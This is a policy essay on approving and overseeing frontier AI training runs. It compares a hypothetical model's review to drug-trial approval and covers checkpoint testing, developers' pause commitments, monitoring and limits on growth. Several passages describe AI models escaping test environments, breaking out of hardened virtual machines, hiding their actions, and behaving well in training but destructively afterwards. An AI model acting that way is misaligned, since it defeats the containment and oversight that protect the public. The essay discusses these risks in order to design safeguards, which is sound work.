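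Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they do so. Belfield considers the worries that disclosure is a burden, helps attackers and reveals trade secrets. The burden should be small because companies already hold the information. To address the other two worries, a company can publish a short statement and give the details only to its government. For example, it might say publicly that its security is sufficient and tell officials privately which RAND security level it has reached.

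Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check how well compute predicted what those models could do.

### A safety case for Heron

A one-page safety case for the run might look like this. Each row supports the main claim that training Heron is acceptably safe.

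| Claim in February | What the developer attaches | Evidence or promise |
|---|---|---|
| The run will use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Rental contract and training schedule | Evidence of capacity, promise not to exceed it |
| Criminals and single insiders can't copy the weights | Report by a hired team that tried to break in | Evidence about today's security, promise to maintain it |
| The loss will be between 1.79 and 1.83 | Results from smaller runs | Evidence for a forecast |
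| Heron will solve 15% to 55% of the hacking test | Small-model results and the record of past forecasts | Weak evidence for a forecast |
| Outside testers will examine a checkpoint every two weeks | Signed contract and reserved computing time | Promise, with evidence that the testers can keep it |
| The run will stop if a checkpoint solves 50% | Written order and a rehearsed shutdown | Promise, with evidence that the shutdown works |
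| Heron can't leave the test environment | Failed escapes by the developer's best existing model | Evidence about a weaker model, promise about Heron |

The rows about present facts provide the firmest evidence, and an authority could refuse the application on those alone. A promise is useful only to the extent that the authority can tell when the developer breaks it, so each promise needs a date and a record that inspectors can examine.

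Another weakness of this safety case is that the hacking forecast and the containment claim could fail together. If Heron is a much better hacker than the developer predicted, it is more likely to escape from barriers that held its predecessor, and the tests every two weeks may then come too late. An authority should ask what would still protect the public if the forecast were badly wrong, and give most weight to measures that don't depend on the forecast, such as physically separating the training cluster from the internet.

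### Why compute decides which runs get a review

An authority can't examine every training run, so it uses compute, which developers can estimate in advance, to choose which runs to review. The computing power for a large run is also hard to acquire in secret, although detecting hidden runs is a separate problem. Belfield expects only a few companies to carry out such runs, once or twice a year each, so a compute threshold exempts everyone else. Work by Zhang and colleagues partly supports using compute as a rough guide, because their ceilings stayed stable on most tests.

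Compute thresholds have always been a proxy for danger, and they are becoming a less reliable one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that new abilities came mainly from bigger pre-training runs. At the time, companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

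A compute threshold counts all training FLOP equally, but a short stretch of reinforcement learning late in training may add the dangerous ability. Even if that compute counts towards the total, as it does for the European Commission, an authority that approved the run based on the pre-training plan won't know about the added stage unless the developer has to report changes.

Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with because a training threshold can't count it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose by 7.8 percentage points when the same weights used more computation to answer. Repeated attempts can matter even more. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. One success may be enough for a hacker, who can often tell which attempt worked.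 Attempts are also cheap. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to defeat AISI's network.

Developers can include repeated attempts in their forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at programming problems. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for runs and numbers of attempts that weren't used to fit it. A forecast for Heron should therefore state the number of attempts, or the budget, that it assumes. A forecast that Heron will fail is of little use if it assumes one attempt and an attacker can make a thousand.

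A fixed threshold also corresponds to more capable models as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, then two years from now a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 5 × 10²⁵ today. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only the few largest systems. That keeps the authority's workload manageable but exempts models as dangerous as those it used to examine. To keep examining models that dangerous, the authority would have to lower the threshold instead, and would soon be reviewing many more companies.

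Caputo suggests more transparency, and monitoring of data, algorithmic advances and the computation used to run models. This would help an authority decide how closely to review a training run. Training compute still seems the best trigger for a review, since test results come too late and "algorithmic advances" are hard to quantify in a law. Crossing the compute threshold should lead only to a review, and staying below it shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe.

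### Whether to require approval

Belfield describes a path from notification through risk assessments to approval, along which independent assessors could comment on safety cases like Heron's. Approval would resemble the consent that regulators already give for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Drug regulators likewise judge a plan before anyone tests a new drug on people. Starting with notification would let the authority compare forecasts with the finished models and learn how far to trust them before it bases any refusals on them.

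The main argument for requiring approval, rather than only notification, is the risk of theft. Under notification alone, an official who finds weak security may have to object after the run has started. Opponents can reply that the authority could inspect and certify a data centre once, without approving every run in it. That may well be enough for a company that trains similar models year after year. It works less well when a run is much larger than the last one, because security that was adequate for the old model may not be adequate for the new one.

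Critics of approval can argue from the forecasting errors above that officials would be guessing, and they are right about refusals based on capability forecasts alone. In the earlier example, a safe model is worth 10, a stolen dangerous model does 100 units of harm and the chance of theft is 10%. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. If later gates reliably keep a dangerous model from being released, and we ignore escapes, training is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p × 100, or 10 − 20p. The authority should therefore refuse only if p is above 50%, and a forecast will rarely justify that much confidence.

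Better security changes the decision more than a better forecast would. Suppose a stolen dangerous model would do 2,000 units of harm, and the chance that the model is dangerous, p, is 5%. With a 10% chance of theft, the expected benefit of training minus the expected harm is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, so the authority should refuse. If the developer reduces the chance of theft to 1%, the result is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and the authority should approve. The forecast is equally uncertain in both cases. Officials can therefore decide sensibly without knowing what the model will be able to do, if they use the forecast to set the required level of protection and base their decision on whether the developer has reached it.

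A more practical complaint is that review would delay training. Belfield's point that companies already hold the information addresses only the worry about paperwork. If the review of Heron takes eight weeks from the start of February, training begins in April instead of March, and a rented data centre stands idle for a month. The developer could avoid most of this delay by submitting its security and containment plans when it signs the rental contract, and adding the capability forecast later, when it has results from its small runs. The authority would also need a deadline, because otherwise a slow review could stop a run without the authority ever giving a reason.

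Another problem is that rivals abroad don't have to wait. If the leading country is four to eight months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimated, a month's delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight, and eventually letting countries import them only if they have a certified regulatory system. This could work while a handful of companies control the supply of chips, but it would fail against a rival that makes its own or learns to train with far fewer of them.

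The better reply is that a rival who steals the weights gains the whole lead at once, so a review that prevents theft can be worth a month's delay even to someone who cares only about staying ahead. This doesn't justify a long argument about what Heron might be able to do. An authority worried about competition could therefore quickly approve any developer whose data centre already meets the highest security level the forecast might call for, and keep the longer reviews for those that don't.

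## Permission to experiment: how drug trials are approved

Drug regulators regularly permit experiments without knowing how they will turn out. Before the first person takes a new drug, the evidence comes from laboratory tests, animals and similar drugs. An authority deciding whether Heron's developer may start training is in much the same position. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the US government's online text of Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, sets out a procedure for permitting drug trials. The company has to show that it is reasonable to give the drug to a few people under supervision, but doesn't have to prove that the drug is safe.

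### What the company submits

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. The law normally bars companies from shipping a drug that the FDA hasn't approved, but an IND in effect exempts the company, so it may ship the drug to the doctors who run its trial. A drug meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals doesn't need an IND.

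The application describes what the drug contains, how the company makes it, how it affected animals and whether anyone has taken it before. A protocol for each study gives the number of subjects, the doses and the measurements that should reveal harm. The company must identify the people who judged the animal results good enough to begin human trials, and say where inspectors can find the records. The company also promises that an independent ethics committee will review every study.

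The FDA asks for less before early trials than before later ones. An early protocol can be brief except on matters critical to safety, such as blood tests, and the company doesn't need final manufacturing specifications until the end of the process. Officials judge the first studies mainly on safety. For later ones, they also check that the trial is scientifically sound enough to support a decision on whether the drug can be sold.

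Mikhail, who was acting head of the FDA's centre for biological drugs, says in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that companies often send too much information because they fear a refusal. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a US health department plan to speed up trials, puts the average time between a company's request for a preliminary meeting and its application at 380 days. The official review then takes at most 30 days, so most of the delay comes from preparation.

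The FDA is piloting a different order, in which companies will submit each part of the application when it is ready, usually starting with the animal results. The 30 days will begin only when the last part arrives. The pilot also lets an outside institution help prepare an application and then run the trial, which gives that institution an interest in a favourable decision. An AI evaluator that both advises a developer and tests its models would have the same conflict of interest.

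### Thirty days, then a power to stop

If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days of receiving the IND, the trial may begin. But for emergency research involving patients who can't give informed consent, the company must wait for written permission.

The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned study or suspends one under way. It can do so if subjects would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running the study aren't qualified, or if the brochure that tells those doctors about the drug's risks is misleading. It can also issue a hold if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risk, so officials don't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. For larger studies, it can also issue one if the plan clearly can't answer the study's question.

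During a hold, the company can't recruit anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. Officials can impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company still can't resume the trial, even though a new trial can start without a reply.

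The FDA's power to stop a trial depends on hearing about problems. If an unexpected reaction kills a subject or threatens a subject's life, the company must report it within seven days of learning of it. The company has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused, as well as new animal results that suggest a significant danger to people, even if somebody else ran the tests.

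### From twenty people to several thousand

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and shows how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 gives the drug to no more than several hundred patients with the disease to see whether it works and what the common short-term risks are. Phase 3 usually includes several hundred to several thousand people.

These numbers limit the harm from a bad drug, but they also limit what a trial can detect. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one person in 1,000. A trial with 80 people has about an 8% chance of including at least one such reaction, and a trial with 3,000 has a 95% chance. A phase 1 trial that finds no serious harm is therefore weak evidence that the drug has no rare harms.

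A single IND can cover several of the three phases. A new study under an existing IND can begin as soon as the company has submitted the protocol to the FDA and the ethics committee has approved it, without a second 30-day wait. The company must also submit an amendment before it raises the dose beyond the plan, extends treatment or significantly increases the number of subjects. After the initial 30-day wait, the FDA relies mostly on reports and its power to impose a hold.

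### What it takes to sell the drug

Selling a drug requires evidence that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA traditionally wanted two well-controlled trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary announced a new default of one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease or an explanation of how the drug works. The agency followed in June with revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

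The second trial guarded against chance results. If a drug does nothing, one trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, but the chance that two both do is only 0.06%. Prasad and Makary reply that biological evidence now provides some of that protection, and that a second trial doesn't help if both have the same flaw, such as comparing the drug with an outdated treatment. Likewise, if a hacking test gives an AI model too little time, running the test twice doesn't make a low score more reassuring.

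Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. The last column shows how many drugs remain at each stage out of 1,000 that enter phase 1.

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 |
| Review for sale | 92% | 67 |

The overall success rate of 6.7% is below the usual benchmark of 10%, but *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier analyses provide poor support for that benchmark. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry have not changed since the previous year. Drugs that small companies developed with AI did much better than others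 in phase 1, with 75% passing, but there were relatively few of them and they did no better in phase 2.

Companies also abandon drugs because they don't work or wouldn't make money, so the table doesn't show how many dangerous drugs the trials caught. Over 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, which shows how little anyone can predict from animal studies. The FDA can still allow those trials because a wrong forecast usually affects few people. The 92% approval rate in the last row doesn't mean the final review is lax, because companies have dropped most of the weak drugs by then. An AI authority that approved nine applications in ten might likewise be doing its job well.

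### Thalidomide reached patients without approval

Thalidomide, a sedative, was already on sale in Europe when the American company Richardson-Merrell applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. Under the 1938 law, the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for better evidence until news arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company never got permission to sell it.

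But companies didn't need the FDA's permission to run trials. While the application was pending, Richardson-Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having infants with deformities. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* describes the trial as an unauthorised marketing programme. The company promoted the samples as safer than other sedatives and hoped doctors would prescribe the drug widely over the Christmas holidays.

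In 1962, Congress brought trials under FDA review, required companies to show that new drugs work, and gave the agency 180 days to reject an application. Current rules make it harder to disguise sales as research. A company may send an experimental drug only to doctors taking part in the trial. It can't advertise or test-market the drug, and it needs written permission to charge for it.

A review might have prevented the injuries, because the manufacturers had skipped tests that could have revealed the danger. Even if the officials had missed it, limiting the number of patients would have helped. About 1% of the American patients were pregnant, so a trial with 80 patients would probably have included about one pregnant woman instead of 207. But with so few pregnant patients, the trial probably wouldn't have revealed the danger.

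A rule for AI could have the same loophole if it strictly controls public release but exempts "testing" or "previews". A preview offered only to Heron's forty client companies, for example, might reach a million employees. The exemption should therefore limit the number of users and the kinds of work, and bar the developer from advertising or selling the preview as a product.

### TGN1412 and the first dose

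In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system. The British medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. Within hours, all six became seriously ill, and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care.

The dose had seemed very cautious because monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much relative to their weight. Later research found that the monkeys lacked the drug's target on the type of immune cell that caused the reaction in people, so a larger safety margin based on monkeys would still have relied on the wrong animal. Laboratory data on how strongly the antibody binds to its target were a better warning, because they implied that the first dose would occupy about 90% of the targets in a human body.

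Staff also gave all six men the drug before anyone could learn from the first man's reaction. The doses were about ten minutes apart, and the severe symptoms took over an hour to appear. The expert group that reviewed the disaster recommended longer gaps between subjects, and starting doses that take account of the smallest amount likely to affect people. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on computer models for calculating such doses, and in September 2026 it changed its regulations to recognise scientifically valid alternatives to animal tests.

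The TGN1412 trial shows that a regulator can follow a sensible procedure and still approve a disastrous experiment. The nearest AI equivalent of the monkeys is an earlier model, which may lack the abilities Heron would use to escape from a test environment. The developer should therefore give one copy of Heron access to one system and wait long enough for problems to appear before starting a hundred more.

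### Heron as an experimental drug

| Drug development | Equivalent for Heron | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Tests of earlier models and of Heron's checkpoints on isolated computers | The testers' own systems |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen employees use Heron without internet access | The developer |
| Phase 2 | Several hundred people at a few client companies use it for one kind of work | The clients and their networks |
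| Phase 3 | Several thousand outside users give it ordinary tasks | The users and anyone Heron can reach |
| Approval for sale | The public gets access | Everyone |

In this comparison, a developer first needs permission before phase 1, in August, not before training starts in March. The FDA doesn't license chemists to make a new compound, and pre-training resembles making one. The comparison is weaker for reinforcement learning, when the model may be carrying out tasks on real computers. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still unreleased. A developer should have to meet the phase 1 conditions before starting any training in which the model may act on real computers.

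Giving a model more power to act is the equivalent of raising a drug's dose. Heron's developer would submit an amendment before giving the model internet access, letting it work unsupervised for a day instead of an hour, or greatly increasing the number of copies. But the developer could withdraw a permission at once and report the change afterwards, as drug companies can when they change a trial to remove an immediate danger.

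A hold on Heron would mean no new users and no new tasks. Copies already at work would stop, unless stopping halfway would cause damage, as it might during repairs to a hospital's database. The authority could impose a hold if Heron tried to leave its test environment, if employees found that it had hidden its actions, or if its hacking score exceeded the level its safeguards could handle. Missing test results should also justify a hold, because otherwise a developer could avoid one by not testing.

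### What a drug can't do

The phases work because a drug's harms fall mainly on the people who take it. Thalidomide is a partial exception because it harmed unborn children, but the number of patients still limited the number of victims. In contrast, one employee could give Heron a task that leads it to break into thousands of companies. Limiting the trial to 50 users would limit the harm only if Heron couldn't reach anything outside the test. In phase 1, the authority should therefore check the barriers around the model before deciding how many users to allow.

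Drug trial subjects agree to the risk, but people whose hospital or bank Heron might attack have not. The FDA must explicitly approve trials without informed consent, which is an argument for requiring explicit approval once an AI model can reach outsiders. The 30-day rule seems adequate for a small trial on isolated computers.

Theft is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. Somebody who steals a box of tablets can harm at most one person per tablet, and drug companies can collect unused supplies when a trial ends. A hold on Heron wouldn't affect stolen copies. Drug regulation therefore offers little guidance on protecting the weights, and it isn't a reason to drop the security check before training.

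Trials are also less informative about a system that can act differently when conditions change. *Certified Safe* raises the possibility that a model could behave well during training and destructively afterwards. A drug may affect the next patient differently, but it can't do this. Drug trials also estimate how often ordinary patients suffer harm, whereas some users of an AI model will search for the one request in a million that gets past its safeguards, which several thousand cooperative users in phase 3 may never find.

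### Would an FDA for AI work?

*Certified Safe* concludes that approval regulation is promising for frontier models. Its proposal borrows mainly from aviation and partly from drug trials. A developer would need an agency's approval before training. The two would then agree on a list of requirements for release, and the developer would run experiments to show that the model meets each one. The paper argues that this suits an industry where only a few companies build the largest models, they all follow similar steps, and they know far more about the risks than the government does.

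The proposal also gives developers a reason to forecast honestly. A developer that predicts a more dangerous model than it gets will have set up protection it didn't need, but if it predicts a safer one, the agency may pause the training. This incentive works only if a pause is worse for the developer than the extra protection, and the proposal doesn't show that it is.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges serious obstacles. Nobody has a complete list of the requirements a safe model must meet, or reliable experiments to test all of them. A developer could falsify its results or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company. Drug companies nearly always recall dangerous products voluntarily to protect their reputation and finances, but an AI developer may profit from keeping an unsafe model in use, so the agency would need the power to order a recall. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first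 version of the law might require approval only before release, and lists better evaluations among its most urgent recommendations.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful. In a 2024 paper, they argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define because many companies may adapt and use the same model. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms, and the harms can spread from one system or person to others. They thought governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, but they didn't reject approval altogether.

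The uncertainty about harms is mainly an argument against a rule based on approval for sale, since a developer can't show that the benefits outweigh risks that nobody can estimate. It is less of a problem for a rule based on the IND, which was made for products that nobody yet understands. The objection that harms spread is a bigger problem for an IND-style rule, which relies on keeping the exposed group small. Carpenter and Ezell's case for learning first is also stronger for approval for sale than for permission to experiment. While an authority waits for better tests of whether a model is safe to sell, it can already check whether an experimental model is securely contained.

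## During the run: checkpoints, halting and limits on growth

Secure containment limits what a model can reach while it trains, but doesn't reveal what the model has learned to do. The developer can test Heron's checkpoints and replace its February forecast with measurements while there is still time to change the rest of the run.

### How a checkpoint test works

Before training starts, the developer decides when to test, which tests to use and what result would be too dangerous. When a test is due, engineers save a checkpoint and give the testers a copy, usually while training continues. The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give the model tools, let it reason at length and retry tasks, and may briefly train the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. They compare the best result with the threshold set before training. If it is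 well below, the run continues. If it is close or above, the developer adds protections, such as stronger isolation, or stops the run.

Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities. Its 2023 policy had called for using 1% of compute on elicitation. The 2024 version instead asked testers to match the effort that attackers would probably make. This standard reflects the actual risk better but is harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge how hard an attacker would try instead of measuring compute.

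Anthropic also stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, because the best tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new risks or be too strict. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. Those concerns about fixed tests are fair, but a developer that chooses its test after seeing the results can probably find one that lets it continue. An authority could let developers replace a test as long as they do so before anyone runs it on the new checkpoint.

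### Why a checkpoint understates the finished model

A pre-training checkpoint is unfinished. Engineers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves the model, and post-training follows. Pre-training loss alone can also miss differences in capability between finished models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have about the same pre-training loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

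A safety margin can allow for such gains. Suppose a Heron checkpoint solves 38% of the hacking test, and post-training and tools added up to 20 points to the developer's earlier models. The finished Heron could then pass the 50% limit, so the developer should add protections now. But a new post-training method could add more than any earlier one did. It is safer to apply the latest post-training methods, even in shortened form, to a copy of the checkpoint and test the copy.

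Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed the margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more FLOP. If a developer triples its FLOP and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. With a sixfold buffer, a model that just passed a test would need six times the effective compute to become dangerous. If the next test came after a fourfold increase, the model would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous. But Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It dropped the number in 2024 because testing methods weren't good enough to support it.

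### A 100-day run

Suppose a training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP a day for 100 days. The developer tests the model on day 1, each time total compute quadruples, and at the end, so the tests fall on days 1, 4, 16, 64 and 100. The run uses almost half its compute in the 48 days between the tests on days 16 and 64. If the model becomes dangerous on day 20, no test can reveal it until day 64.

Testing each time compute doubles adds tests on days 2, 8 and 32. The test on day 32 is the most useful, since it cuts the delay in this case from 44 days to 12. But this schedule doesn't shorten the wait between days 64 and 100, because compute grows by only 56% in that time.

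| Schedule | Days of tests | Longest gap | Average delay | Computing time for elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quadrupling | 1, 4, 16, 64, 100 | 48 days | 19 days | 1.9 days |
| Every doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 100 | 36 days | 13 days | 2.3 days |
| Every two weeks | 14, 28, 42, 56, 70, 84, 98, 100 | 14 days | 7 days | 4.9 days |

The average delay is the average time between the model becoming dangerous and the next test, if the danger is equally likely to appear at any moment after day 1. The last column gives the total compute used for testing, in days of the whole cluster's time, if each test uses 1% of the compute spent so far.

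Testing at every doubling therefore takes only about ten more hours of computing. The testers' time is scarcer. If a thorough test takes a week, they will still be working on the first checkpoint when those from days 2 and 4 arrive. If the developer pauses training to wait for each result, testing at every doubling adds seven weeks to the run and testing at every quadrupling adds four. If training continues, the results for the day 16 checkpoint arrive on day 23, when total compute is already 44% higher.

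Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In 2024 it decided to test instead after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise to test at every doubling of effective compute.

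The starting point matters as much as the multiple. If the developer counts from its previous model, and that model took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the first quadrupling comes on day 100, when the run ends, so the developer doesn't have to test anything during the run. A six-month deadline wouldn't require a test during the run either, because the run lasts just over three months.

Testing every two weeks takes as many tests as testing at each doubling of compute, and it halves the average delay between a danger appearing and the next test. If the danger is equally likely to appear in each doubling, testing at doublings is slightly quicker, with an average delay of 7 days instead of 8. But the earliest checkpoints of a frontier run are usually weaker than models already in use, so the later weeks deserve more attention.

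Calendar-based tests are also necessary after day 100, because three months of post-training might use only 5% more compute, which would never trigger a test based on doubling. A sensible rule would require a test every time compute doubles or every two weeks, whichever comes first, starting when the run matches the developer's previous best model. It would also require a test before reinforcement learning begins and before the model gets powerful new tools.

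### Anthropic's promise to pause

A test during training protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result. In 2023 Anthropic promised, in wording quoted by PC Gamer, to temporarily pause training more powerful models if scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The 2024 version of the commitment still ruled out training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic later loosened what counted as adequate. In May 2025, for example, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, arguing that the danger didn't warrant that protection.

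In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant update yet. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

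The July version still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or would come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own risk, Anthropic will delay until its protections are as good as theirs.

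The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, so the promise does not apply where people would probably need it most. The company says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so.

Its main reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

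The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company has essentially replaced hard commitments with arguments that it judges reasonable itself, and that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Outsiders can use these reports to criticise the company's reasoning, but they can't stop a run.

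The argument about careless rivals is a good reason not to rely on a single company's promise, but it is much weaker against a law that applies to every frontier developer. Anthropic itself says third parties should judge whether all frontier developers have made an adequate case for safety. Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in 8 of 12 company policies in December 2025. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight, and it changed two months later.

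### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, so it needs safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

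There were reasons to doubt the promise. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The same critic thought the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high". Sixteen months later, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that threshold, and it confirmed this on September 1.

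Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to require its strictest isolation for Astra and to keep many training and evaluation jobs on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first. Other developers should do the same, because a halt that also stops safety tests makes it hard to show when training can resume.

But Axios reported that a different unreleased model caused the damage at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has said that Astra was the first model it designated Critical in hacking. A rule that requires protection only at the Critical level would therefore have applied too late. Axios also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, now that its models were reaching the thresholds. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was adding protections, but both companies revised their rules just as the dangers those rules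 described were getting close.

Outside testers found in 2026 that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of its reinforcement learning runs. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI has since required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. By November it was monitoring every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

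The August system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. That hour is much shorter than the weeks between checkpoint tests, but still long for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about five hours to defeat AISI's hardest network. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

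OpenAI has since tightened the procedure. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Isolation also needs regular testing. In the work behind *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

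Monitoring can't replace checkpoint tests, because it detects only what a model does. If a model has learned to break into networks but hasn't tried to, monitoring won't detect that ability.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. These are good rules for an authority to adopt, but everyone with a veto works for the company, so the authority could require at least one veto holder from outside it.

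OpenAI's conduct also bears on Anthropic's claim that stopping alone isn't viable for a company. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which its leaders said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It still released new flagship models in September and November. A developer can evidently survive a pause of weeks, although we can infer little from this about a year-long pause.

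### Limits on growth

A growth limit restricts how much larger or more capable the next model may be, even if no test has yet found a danger. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits.

The simplest version limits inputs. An authority could let each new run use up to four times the compute of the largest run that has passed a review. A developer that wanted to use 100 times as much would need to pass reviews at 4, 16 and 64 times the original amount first. Smaller steps reduce the chance of a dangerous surprise but require more reviews.

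FLOP are relatively easy to count, but a fixed cap, like a fixed threshold, becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, effective compute under the cap can grow 2.8-fold a year, and the authority would have to lower the cap by about 65% a year to prevent that growth. Developers could also get around the cap by dividing a run between subsidiaries or training a small model on the output of a large one. The authority can count the large model's compute too, but then it needs records of where the training data came from.

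OpenAI's chief scientist wants to limit a measure of the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing models by perplexity, which is calculated from the same loss that scaling laws predict. OpenAI measures it on private code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. These probabilities are higher than Heron's because code is easier to predict than ordinary text.

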